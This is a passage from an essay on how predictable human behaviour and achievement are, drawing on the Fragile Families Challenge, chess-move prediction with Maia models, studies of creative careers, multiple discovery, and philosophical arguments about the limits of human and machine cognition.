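The strongest evidence against predictability comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000. Competing teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including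 the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The teams also received the outcomes for half the families to learn from, which made the task easier than a true forecast.

The organisers received 160 valid entries and scored them on families whose outcomes no team had seen. The score, $R^2$, is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means that it is 2.5 per cent smaller.

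A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. Many teams had used advanced machine learning, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team found the same families hard to predict. For eviction, the errors were large for families that had been evicted and small for the rest, as happens when a model gives nearly everyone a low risk.

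Salganik and colleagues warn that their results cover six outcomes in one dataset. But the study is unusually good evidence of what researchers could do with that dataset. One team's poor method is unlikely to explain the result, because 160 teams worked on the same data and faced a final test they couldn't see.

### Why groups, habits and next actions are easier

Forecasts for groups are more accurate than forecasts for individuals because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 commuters is in the expected place 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 700 will be somewhere else, and the number will nearly always be between 620 and 780, so a transport planner can rely on it. If a snowstorm keeps half of them at home, the errors are no longer independent and the forecast fails for the group too.

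Language models can make shared errors of the same kind. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. With around 700 participants in a typical study, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.04. The figures imply that averaging the answers of about ten real people would have estimated the human average as accurately as the twins did. The twins were still better at predicting averages than individuals. Their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with individual people's answers, so even the best linear correction would leave a typical error of 0.98 standard deviations for each person.

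Habits are easier to forecast because they provide many examples of the same event. Three months of phone records contain about a dozen Monday mornings, and the next Monday will probably resemble them. But a family's records contain few or no evictions, so the forecaster has to learn from other families, whose circumstances differ. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in new situations, such as first visits to a restaurant or unfamiliar questions put to twins.

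Errors also build up over time. If errors were independent, a forecaster who is right about 93 per cent of single hours would get all 24 hours right on only about one day in six. Real errors cluster, since someone who is away on holiday is away all day, so the forecaster would get more whole days right than that. Forecasting one hour at a time also has the advantage that the forecaster learns where the person is before each new forecast. Centaur likewise sees every earlier choice before predicting the next one. Forecasters using the Fragile Families data had nothing from the six years before the outcomes, when a family's circumstances could have changed considerably.

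### Noise or missing information?

A poor forecast may mean that the behaviour is partly random, or only that the forecaster lacked some relevant fact. We can separate the possibilities by writing $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for what the forecaster knows, $Z$ for everything that anyone could have recorded beforehand, and $f(X)$ for the forecast. The average squared error is then the sum of three parts:

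$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[(Y-E[Y\mid Z])^2] + E[(E[Y\mid Z]-E[Y\mid X])^2] + E[(E[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2].$$

The first part is noise that would remain even for the best-informed observer. The second comes from missing information, and more data about the person would reduce it. The third comes from not making the best use of the available information, and a better method or more examples would reduce it.

Much of what looks like noise in human behaviour is missing information. When Song and colleagues counted only how often people went to each place and ignored the order of their visits, the typical upper limit on predictive accuracy was about 30 per cent. Including the order raised the limit to 93 per cent. Park and colleagues raised accuracy from 60 to 73 per cent by giving the same model more information about each person, so at least 12 percentage points of the original error did not come from participants'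 inconsistency.

Repeating the questions, as Park and colleagues did, gives some idea of the noise, but people's consistency isn't a strict ceiling on a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a man has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes each time he is asked a question. His answers on two occasions will match 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. Measured consistency may also be too high, because people may remember what they said two weeks ago and repeat it. So the 79.5 per cent is a useful benchmark, but a good enough forecaster might exceed it.

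For the Fragile Families outcomes, nobody knows how much of the error is noise. The agreement between teams doesn't prove that they extracted everything the data contained, because they all learned from the same 2,100 or so families, a small number for almost 13,000 variables, and may have missed the same patterns. Some information was certainly missing, because the organisers removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and no variable could record that a landlord would decide to sell three years later. Researchers also can't measure the noise by repeating a childhood, as they can by repeating a survey. The results therefore show only that noise accounts for at most about 80 per cent of the variation in grades and 95 per cent of the variation in evictions.

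## Are exceptional people harder to predict?

According to step 10 of the argument, observers can beat a baseline when they forecast exceptional people as well as ordinary ones. The forecasting studies described so far don't test this, because none singled out people of unusual ability. Chess allows a direct test, since ratings measure each player's strength and websites record every move. The best players' individual moves seem slightly easier to predict than those of weak players. In science and the arts, forecasters can estimate how often a person will succeed, but not which work will be the great one or what it will contain.

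### How Maia learns to predict chess moves

A player's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. On the common Elo scale, someone rated 200 above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent of the points. The average rating on the chess website Lichess was 1,525 in 2020, and a few players there are above 3,000.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first checked whether ordinary chess engines, which look for the best move, can predict what people play. Versions of Stockfish, the strongest engine at the time, matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and versions of another engine, Leela, matched it at most 46 per cent of the time. Programmers often weaken an engine by limiting how far it looks ahead, but this didn't make Stockfish's moves more like people's. Its strongest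 versions best predicted players of almost every level, including weak ones.

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learns from games between people, whereas Leela learns by playing against itself. Maia receives a position from one of these games, along with the last six moves by each side, and gives each possible move a probability. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the move the person actually played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1,100 to 1,900. On new games, each version was most accurate for players near its own level, predicting 51 to 53 per cent of their moves correctly. A random guess among 20 or more legal moves would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

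Later versions use one network for all levels. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a model trained on 169 million games. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), this model sorts ratings into 11 categories. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), treats rating as a continuous scale. It learns one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5,000, and mixes them in proportion. For a player rated 1,500, it mixes 70 per cent of the first list with 30 per cent of the second. Researchers can therefore change the rating while keeping the position and network the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a higher rating brings deeper layers of the network into use. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in a standard set of fast games, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2.

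### Are strong players easier to predict?

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared the two models on moves from somewhat slower games. These are the percentages of moves they predicted correctly:

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1,200 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| 1,500–1,800 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| 2,100–2,300 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| 2,500–2,800 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Above 2,800 | 48.5 | 58.0 |

The model's accuracy at predicting moves rises with a player's rating, then drops for the very best players. Monroe and colleagues think weak players' moves are simple but noisy, so accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent, while strong players' moves are more consistent but harder to work out. In support of this, they found that making the model larger improved its accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

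The drop in accuracy for the highest-rated players may come from the model rather than the players. Maia-3 was trained with all games above 2,600 in one group, which had no more games than any 100-point band below it. That group gave the model no information about how a 3,000-rated player differs from a 2,700-rated player.

Carlson tried to fill this gap with calculation. In his system, Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish scores each one by looking ahead, and a small network uses those scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For players above 3,000, this raised accuracy from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent, including a small contribution from data on each player's style. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent for players rated 2,500 to 2,600, but Carlson had engine scores for few of their moves, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the engine helped more as ratings rose. On the measure used for Centaur,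 where lower is better, engine scores improved forecasts by 2 per cent for players between 2,800 and 2,900 and by 10 per cent above 3,000. In the board game Go, a similar search improved forecasts of professionals but not of amateurs.

Some of these players may have been using engines. Computer accounts and known cheaters made up 76 to 98 per cent of the data above 3,000 before Carlson removed them. Any cheaters that Lichess had missed would make Stockfish look better at predicting people than it is. The results from Go are reassuring, because the search helped just as clearly with professional games from 2014 and 2015, before Go programs were strong enough to copy. The group above 3,000 also had only 105 players.

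### Few good moves, or a strong predictor?

When only one move is best, a perfect player would be predictable to anyone who could find that move, just as the disturbance can determine an ideal regulator's response. Human players are partly like this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's models predicted moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best, and when the player chose a good move. Many positions with only one good move are also easy, such as those where a player has to recapture a piece.

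But this explains only part of the accuracy. In a sample of about 49,000 moves by players above 2,800 in Carlson's data, only 49 per cent were Stockfish's first choice. Always predicting Stockfish's first choice would therefore be less accurate than using Maia-3, which was right about 61 per cent of the time at that level. Even elite players, at least in fast games, have predictable habits besides choosing the best move.

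For the same reason, a program can predict amateurs well without playing well. Maia predicted them better than much stronger engines did, and letting the original Maia look ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. With the best players, looking ahead helps most when Maia-3's top prediction loses to a tactic and the player sees the tactic. A version of Carlson's system without engine scores predicted the former world champion Magnus Carlsen 6 per cent worse than Maia-3 did, while the full version did 10 per cent better, though on only 373 moves. So predicting the best players requires both knowledge of human habits and strong calculation, which Stockfish can supply because it is stronger than any human.

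As with hourly forecasts of location, errors build up over a sequence. With 68.4 per cent accuracy on each move and independent errors, a forecaster would get all 40 of a player's moves right in about one game in four million.

### Recognising a player from the moves

Computers can often identify chess players from their games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models each trained on one person's games. The researchers identified players by checking whose model best fitted a set of games. With 100 games per player, they picked the right person out of 400 in 98.3 per cent of cases. With only late moves from ten games, the figure fell to 11 per cent. The models also learned a player's typical blunders.

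*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a single network for all chess players. It converts a player's games into a list of 512 numbers, which is matched to the most similar list from a known player. Given 100 games, this method picked the right amateur out of 2,844 in 98 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when given only moves from the 15th onwards. Among 2,157 high-ranking players, it was right only 31 per cent of the time on those later moves.

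High-ranking players may be harder to tell apart because they more often find the same good moves. But the network may also have been less accurate because it had learned from amateurs and because high-ranking players' games tended to be faster. Retraining it on high-ranking players made it less accurate still, perhaps because there were far fewer of them to learn from. These results don't settle whether high-ranking players have less individual style.

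A program can also recognise a player without being much better at predicting the next move. Knowing a player's style improved Carlson's accuracy above 3,000 by only 0.2 percentage points. Recognition is possible because small preferences add up over many games. Suppose one player chooses the sharper of two moves 55 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time. Over 3,000 such choices, the first will make about 150 more sharp moves than the second, a difference far too large to be chance. But knowing who is playing hardly helps to predict any single choice.

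### When does the best work come?

A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, but nobody can list the papers a physicist might write next. Researchers who study creative careers have therefore mostly tried to predict how successful a person's works will be.

The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed an *equal-odds* rule, which says that each of a person's works has about the same chance of success, so the number of successes depends on the number of attempts. If one piece in twenty succeeds, a composer who writes 200 can expect ten successes and a composer who writes 20 can expect one. The rule doesn't fit easily with Ashby's account of genius as selection, because it implies that creators don't get noticeably better with experience at judging which of their works will succeed. Ashby could reply that most of the selection happens earlier, among ideas that never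 become finished works.

In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues counted the citations that scientists' papers received in their first ten years and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers. Many scientists have their biggest success fairly early, mainly because they publish more papers then. If the order is random, the chance that the next paper will be cited more than all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$. A scientist with 49 papers has a 1 in 50 chance of surpassing them all with the next. If she publishes 100 papers, the most cited is equally likely to be in the first 50 or the last 50.

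Scientists still differ in how much impact their papers typically have. Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations $c_{i\alpha}$ of scientist $i$'s paper $\alpha$ as a personal factor multiplied by luck:

$$c_{i\alpha}=Q_i\,p_\alpha.$$

The luck factor $p_\alpha$ is drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone, while $Q_i$ stays the same throughout a career. The survey *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating it:

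$$Q_i=e^{\langle\log c_{i\alpha}\rangle-\mu_p},$$

where $\langle\log c_{i\alpha}\rangle$ is the average logarithm of the scientist's citations and $\mu_p$ is the average logarithm of luck. Suppose that $\mu_p$ is zero and three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations. Averaging the logarithms gives $Q=20$, and a colleague with $Q=40$ should typically get twice as many citations per paper. The model therefore departs from any version of equal odds in which all scientists have the same chance of a hit.

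If luck multiplies citations by at least seven about one time in 40, the scientist with $Q=20$ can expect two of her next 80 papers to get at least 140 citations, but the model can't predict which two. The same division into productivity, a personal factor and luck describes careers in film, music and books, according to *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019).

$Q$ may not measure talent, however. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an updated version of an older model could also explain the findings. In this model, authors pick a few papers at random and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations collect more. A forecaster can use $Q$ whatever it measures, but anyone asking whether exceptional ability is predictable can't assume that a high $Q$ indicates it.

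Successes also come in clusters. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) replaces the constant $Q$ with a level that can rise for a time. Most artists, film directors and scientists had at least one hot streak, lasting about four years for scientists and between five and six for artists and directors. People did not produce more work during a streak, which could begin at any point in a career. A forecaster who notices a streak can therefore expect the next few works to do better than usual, but can't easily foresee when one will start. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) found that people tended to try varied styles or topics before a streak and then concentrate on one. This pattern is a clue to when a streak will start, but it is easier to spot in a finished career than in one still under way.

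### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. If the state of a field largely determines what its best researchers discover next, even a genius's discoveries depend on something an observer could study.

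The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the cases that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, whose unpublished work included many findings that later scientists made independently. Merton still had a place for genius, which he saw as one person doing the work of many good scientists. He counted 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. Merton (1963) noted that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since scientists, historians, inventors, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the pattern.

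Critics question how people count such cases. Two discoveries may look the same only when described broadly. Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele both isolated oxygen, but neither understood it as Antoine Lavoisier did. Some discoverers had also read the same books or heard rumours of each other's results, so they weren't fully independent. The discoveries may also be decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The rediscovery suggests that someone would eventually have found the laws without Mendel, but it would not have helped anyone predict when.

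A list of multiples also leaves out discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, 368 apples are left on the tree, 368 have one hand on them and 264 have two or more. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined exactly 264 multiples, and Price's model comes close to their breakdown:

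| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

Price chose the number of apples to suit the data, and his model produces too few of the largest groups. But it shows that chance can produce hundreds of multiples even when more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade. The historical cases are good evidence that a field limits what its members can find at a given time, but weak evidence that any particular discovery had to happen then. They also come from science and technology, so they don't suggest that someone else was about to write a novel like *Bleak House*.

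### Can anyone predict a new idea?

To use the state of a field to predict a genius's next discovery, an observer would have to work out what the field is about to reveal. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this is impossible in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was the belief that history follows laws that let us foresee its course. Mises Wire sets out the core of the argument in three steps:

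1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict by rational methods how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended that step by arguing that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friends ask what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so he invents it.

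This argument works well against detailed forecasts of ideas that nobody has had, but it doesn't rule out every forecast of a discovery. Someone can describe a discovery before knowing whether it is true. Physicists had a theory of the Higgs boson from 1964, and by the time experimenters found it in 2012, many had expected the discovery for years. A mathematician can predict that somebody will prove a famous conjecture within twenty years without having any idea of the proof. Forecasts can also be uncertain. An observer who gives each of three candidate explanations a probability has predicted something about the answer without knowing it.

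Popper's argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of how fast a field will grow or where discoveries are likely. A funding agency can estimate how many papers on batteries chemists will publish next year, and can use Sinatra's model to estimate how often one chemist will publish a highly cited paper. Popper accepted conditional forecasts too, and *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that his argument allows for "predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions".

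The argument also applies only when a discovery is new to the forecaster. Popper claimed to prove that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. That doesn't prevent a teacher who knows Pythagoras's theorem from predicting that a gifted pupil will find it. Similarly, chess engines can usually find the strong moves that a grandmaster might play. But nobody watching Darwin work towards natural selection in 1838 already had the theory.

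## Do language, writing and culture remove the bounds?

Ashby argues that a person can take in and process only a limited amount, but people can extend their thinking by writing down intermediate results, consulting others and building on work from centuries ago. According to step 5 of the argument, these aids raise the limit on human intelligence but do not remove it. Some thinkers hold that human thought has no fixed boundary. Others hold that some truths will stay out of reach however much help people have.

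### What a person with a pencil can compute

Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by fixed rules. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and argued that such machines could do anything a clerk could do by rule. One of them, the universal machine, can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently.

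A person with enough paper can compute anything that a digital computer can by carrying out the program line by line. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), treated the person's paper as the counterpart of the machine's memory. A hundred sheets with 50 lines of 30 digits each hold 150,000 digits, or about 500,000 bits, which was three times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester.

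Turing added that all digital computers are equivalent "considerations of speed apart", but a person calculating by hand is far slower than a modern processor. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates that a person takes roughly seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. At that rate, a clerk would need 7 billion seconds, or about 220 years without sleep, to do the billion additions that a processor of modest speed by current standards can do in one second. The sums would fill some 11 million of Turing's sheets, a stack about a kilometre high.

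The clerk would also make mistakes. At one slip per 10,000 additions, a billion additions would contain 100,000 slips. But if a second clerk repeats the work and slips equally often, independently of the first, both will get the same addition wrong only about ten times, and even then they will rarely write down the same wrong answer. So people can deal with most errors by spending more time.

Some methods take too long for any person or machine. A truth table tests whether a logical formula is true in every possible case, and a formula built from $n$ simple statements has $2^n$ cases. With 40 statements, a clerk who checked one case a second would need about 35,000 years. With 100 statements, a machine that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years. So universality doesn't give people and computers the same cognitive range, because that range depends on how much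 time and paper they have.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further and thinks people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If our brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch says, we can make up for it with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something else, part of the world is inexplicable to us, a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

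In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that human brains can think anything that intelligent machines can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both. According to the interview series Conversations with Tyler, he thinks the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever understand it fully.

The problem with the first half is that computing something differs from understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kind of method Turing analysed must require no insight or ingenuity from the person who carries it out. His result therefore covers exactly the work people can do without understanding it. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that in kindergarten he could have learned every symbol manipulation that Boolean logic needs. He would have had no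 idea why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

Deutsch treats explaining as another kind of universality, which people reached in a single jump, but he offers this partly as a guess and admits that we have little explanation of the abilities involved. Without such an explanation, it is hard to check whether people have made the jump.

In the second half of his argument, Deutsch overlooks the possibility that one kind of mind can grasp an explanation that another can't. Dogs can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch could reply that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, but that assumes what he set out to show.

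It is also unclear where universality begins. DragonGod argued on LessWrong that a mind can surpass a universal learner only in speed and memory. A commenter asked in reply at what IQ people become universal. If everyone is universal, then anyone with eternal youth and a laptop could eventually invent quantum theory, which the commenter doubted. If there is a cut-off, its position needs an explanation. If universality comes in degrees, some other mind might have more of it than any human.

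The best reply is that people who have the ability may never use it. Deutsch argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, people capable of innovation invented almost nothing because their cultures trained children never to deviate. This is possible, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure to understand on upbringing. Ashby's claim had the same weakness when his defenders traced every unexplained success to information received earlier.

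Computers also seem to extend what people can establish more than what they can understand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases settles the question, but nobody keeps all the cases in mind. If the only proof of some theorem consisted of a billion unrelated cases, people could have good reason to believe it without having what they would call an explanation.

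### Unlimited sentences in a limited life

Language seems to offer a more direct way around the limits. As the American linguist Noam Chomsky stressed in the 1950s, a finite grammar can produce an unlimited number of sentences because some of its rules apply to their own results. "Ann left" fits inside "Ben thinks that Ann left", which fits inside "Cara doubts that Ben thinks that Ann left". Any sentence can be extended this way, so there is no longest one. Unlike a thermostat, which has two responses, a speaker has no fixed list to choose from.

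But a speaker can use only a tiny share of what the grammar allows. At Ashby's 10 bits a word, there are about $10^{60}$ different sentences of twenty words. Someone reading at an ordinary speed for sixteen hours a day over 80 years would read about 330 million sentences of that length. If all 8 billion people alive did this and no two read the same sentence, together they would read fewer than one in $10^{41}$ of the possible sentences.

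Some grammatical sentences are too hard to follow. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Most people lose track because they have to remember three nouns before they reach the first verb. Chomsky and George Miller explained this in 1963 by distinguishing the grammar, which sets no limit on sentence length, from the memory a listener uses to apply it, which is limited. Writing the sentence down helps, since a reader can mark which verb belongs to which noun.

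A language can have unlimited sentences and still have no sentence for some things. A participant in the DragonGod debate compares language to number systems. A notation that can write any whole number may still have no way to write a fraction. People can extend their notation, as they did with fractions, but only when they notice that something is missing.

Mathematicians can prove that no language can describe every real number individually. We can give each finite sentence in a language its own whole number, just as we can with computer programs. The German mathematician Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no description of their own in any given language. Any machine that works with finite strings of symbols has the same limit, so this limit gives neither humans nor machines an advantage.

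### One person or a civilisation?

Societies have achieved far more than any of their members could have alone. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce new tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a handful of skilled calculators turned them into instructions, and 60 to 80 clerks did the sums. According to the English mathematician Charles Babbage, most of the clerks could only add and subtract. Eighty such clerks, working round the clock at Nordhaus's speed, could do the billion additions in less than three years, instead of the 220 one person would need.

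That is true only if the additions are independent. If each sum needs the result of the one before, eighty clerks are no faster than one. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl's rule covers the cases in between. If a share $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence and $n$ people divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one person by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}.$$

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, eighty clerks are about nine times as fast as one, and a million clerks are less than ten times as fast.

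People also have to tell one another what they have found. If a research director had a thousand scientists who each wrote her a 500-word report every day, she would need 36 hours at an ordinary reading speed to read one day's reports. Deputies could summarise them, but they would have to leave out nearly everything, and they might not recognise a detail that matters to another department.

Even small groups often fail to combine what their members know. In an experiment that Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the facts so that no member's share showed who was best, fewer than a quarter did. The members mostly discussed what they all already knew.

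Writing gets around some of these difficulties, because readers can consult a book long after its author has died. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that aids such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook just as others recall it from memory. If they are right, the size of the brain doesn't fix the mind's capacity. But Otto still has to read the notebook, and it doesn't speed up his eyes or attention. Someone who read a book a day for 80 years would finish about 29,000 books, less than 3 per cent of a library of a million.

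What a machine should be compared with depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could replace her doctor should compare it with a doctor who has colleagues, textbooks and a laboratory. If the question is whether machines could discover things that humanity can't, the comparison should be with humanity as a whole. Step 7 of the argument, that people can build machines with a wider range than their own, is ambiguous in the same way, because "their own" could refer to each builder, the whole team or everyone alive.

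A language model isn't an isolated thinker either. It learns from text by millions of people, and its owner can run thousands of copies. A civilisation that makes full use of a machine can do whatever the machine can, so the machine can't outperform it. It still makes sense to ask whether a machine could outperform humanity without machines.

### Are some truths closed to the human mind?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people could not understand everything, however much time and help they had. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Rats are presumably closed to particle physics. A rat with a bigger memory or an extra thousand years would make no progress, because it can't form the concept of a particle.

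McGinn's main example is consciousness. He accepts that some natural property of the brain explains it. But he argues that introspection shows us our experiences and nothing of the brain, while the senses show us the brain only as an object in space. He also argues that theories meant to explain what the senses show will never need to include consciousness. If neither introspection nor the study of the brain through the senses can reveal the property, people may never find it, even if it would be obvious to a different kind of mind.

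The last part of this argument is the weakest. Physicists have used mathematics to form concepts very remote from anything they can see, such as curved spacetime. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey doesn't understand the theory of the electron or even questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This shows that we differ from monkeys, but we may not be able to understand the answer to every question we can ask.

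*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, 2017) argues that people may be able to represent something accurately even if they can't grasp it intuitively. Many physicists, for example, can calculate with quantum mechanics and test it although they can't picture what it describes.

Nobody can give an example of a truth that people can't conceive, since giving one would require conceiving it, so any evidence for closure would have to be indirect. We would have reason to suspect closure if a machine made predictions that always came true, and generations of gifted students failed to learn its theory even though it was no longer than others they had mastered. If the theory took up a billion pages, their failure would show only that people read slowly and forget. So far there is no clear case of a short theory that people can't learn, but this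 is only weak evidence against closure because people have only just begun to build machines that might supply one.

### Does Gödel's theorem put minds above machines?

Other philosophers have argued from mathematics that people can do something no machine can. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, built an argument on this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two later books. In outline:

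1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so if it is consistent there is a true statement, G, that it can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician can prove something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

The standard objection concerns step 3. Gödel's proof shows the mathematician only that G is true *if the machine's rules are consistent*, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G itself is true, she would have to know that the rules are consistent. By step 1 they match her own mathematical reasoning, and nobody can show that human reasoning is free of contradictions. Even Gottlob Frege, a careful logician, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told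 him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. A complete set of rules for a mathematician's brain might also be far too long for her to examine.

In 1950, Turing had already answered an early form of the argument based on his own theorem that every machine fails on some question about machines. One can find such a question by building a second machine that sends the first the query "Will the second machine ever answer yes?" The second machine answers yes if the first answers no, and gives no answer if the first answers yes. The first machine must therefore give a wrong answer or none. Turing admitted that seeing a machine fail gives people a certain feeling of superiority, but he thought they gave too many wrong answers themselves to attach much importance to it. Outdoing one machine also doesn't show that a person can outdo every machine, because another may be able to answer the question.

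People can face the same kind of trap. "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" seems true to everyone else, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded from the theorem only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

### Can anyone model a brain?

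Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that machines can never match human intelligence, or even a crow's. They say the only way to build a machine with human intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. They argue that nobody can build such a model of any complex system, including the brain. They compare machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and think only a discovery more far-reaching than calculus could change their conclusion.

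Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that the laws of physics allow a program to emulate anything a physical object does, in any level of detail, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the underlying principle an open question. Turing and Church analysed what human clerks can calculate, and their arguments don't show that a computer can simulate every physical system.

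Landgrebe and Smith's argument has two weaknesses even if that question stays open. One is that matching a system's abilities doesn't require predicting its exact behaviour. Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three months from now, but their models can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could reason as well as a particular person without having the same thoughts at the same moments.

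Engineers don't need to copy the brain. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and chess engines beat every human player by methods that differ greatly from a grandmaster's. Turing allowed for machines that engineers had built largely by experiment, and so couldn't satisfactorily explain. Companies train language models in much this way.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversation machines are bound to fail, but later evidence has weakened this argument. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the claim that machines can't hold a conversation, though five minutes is too short to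 establish general intelligence.

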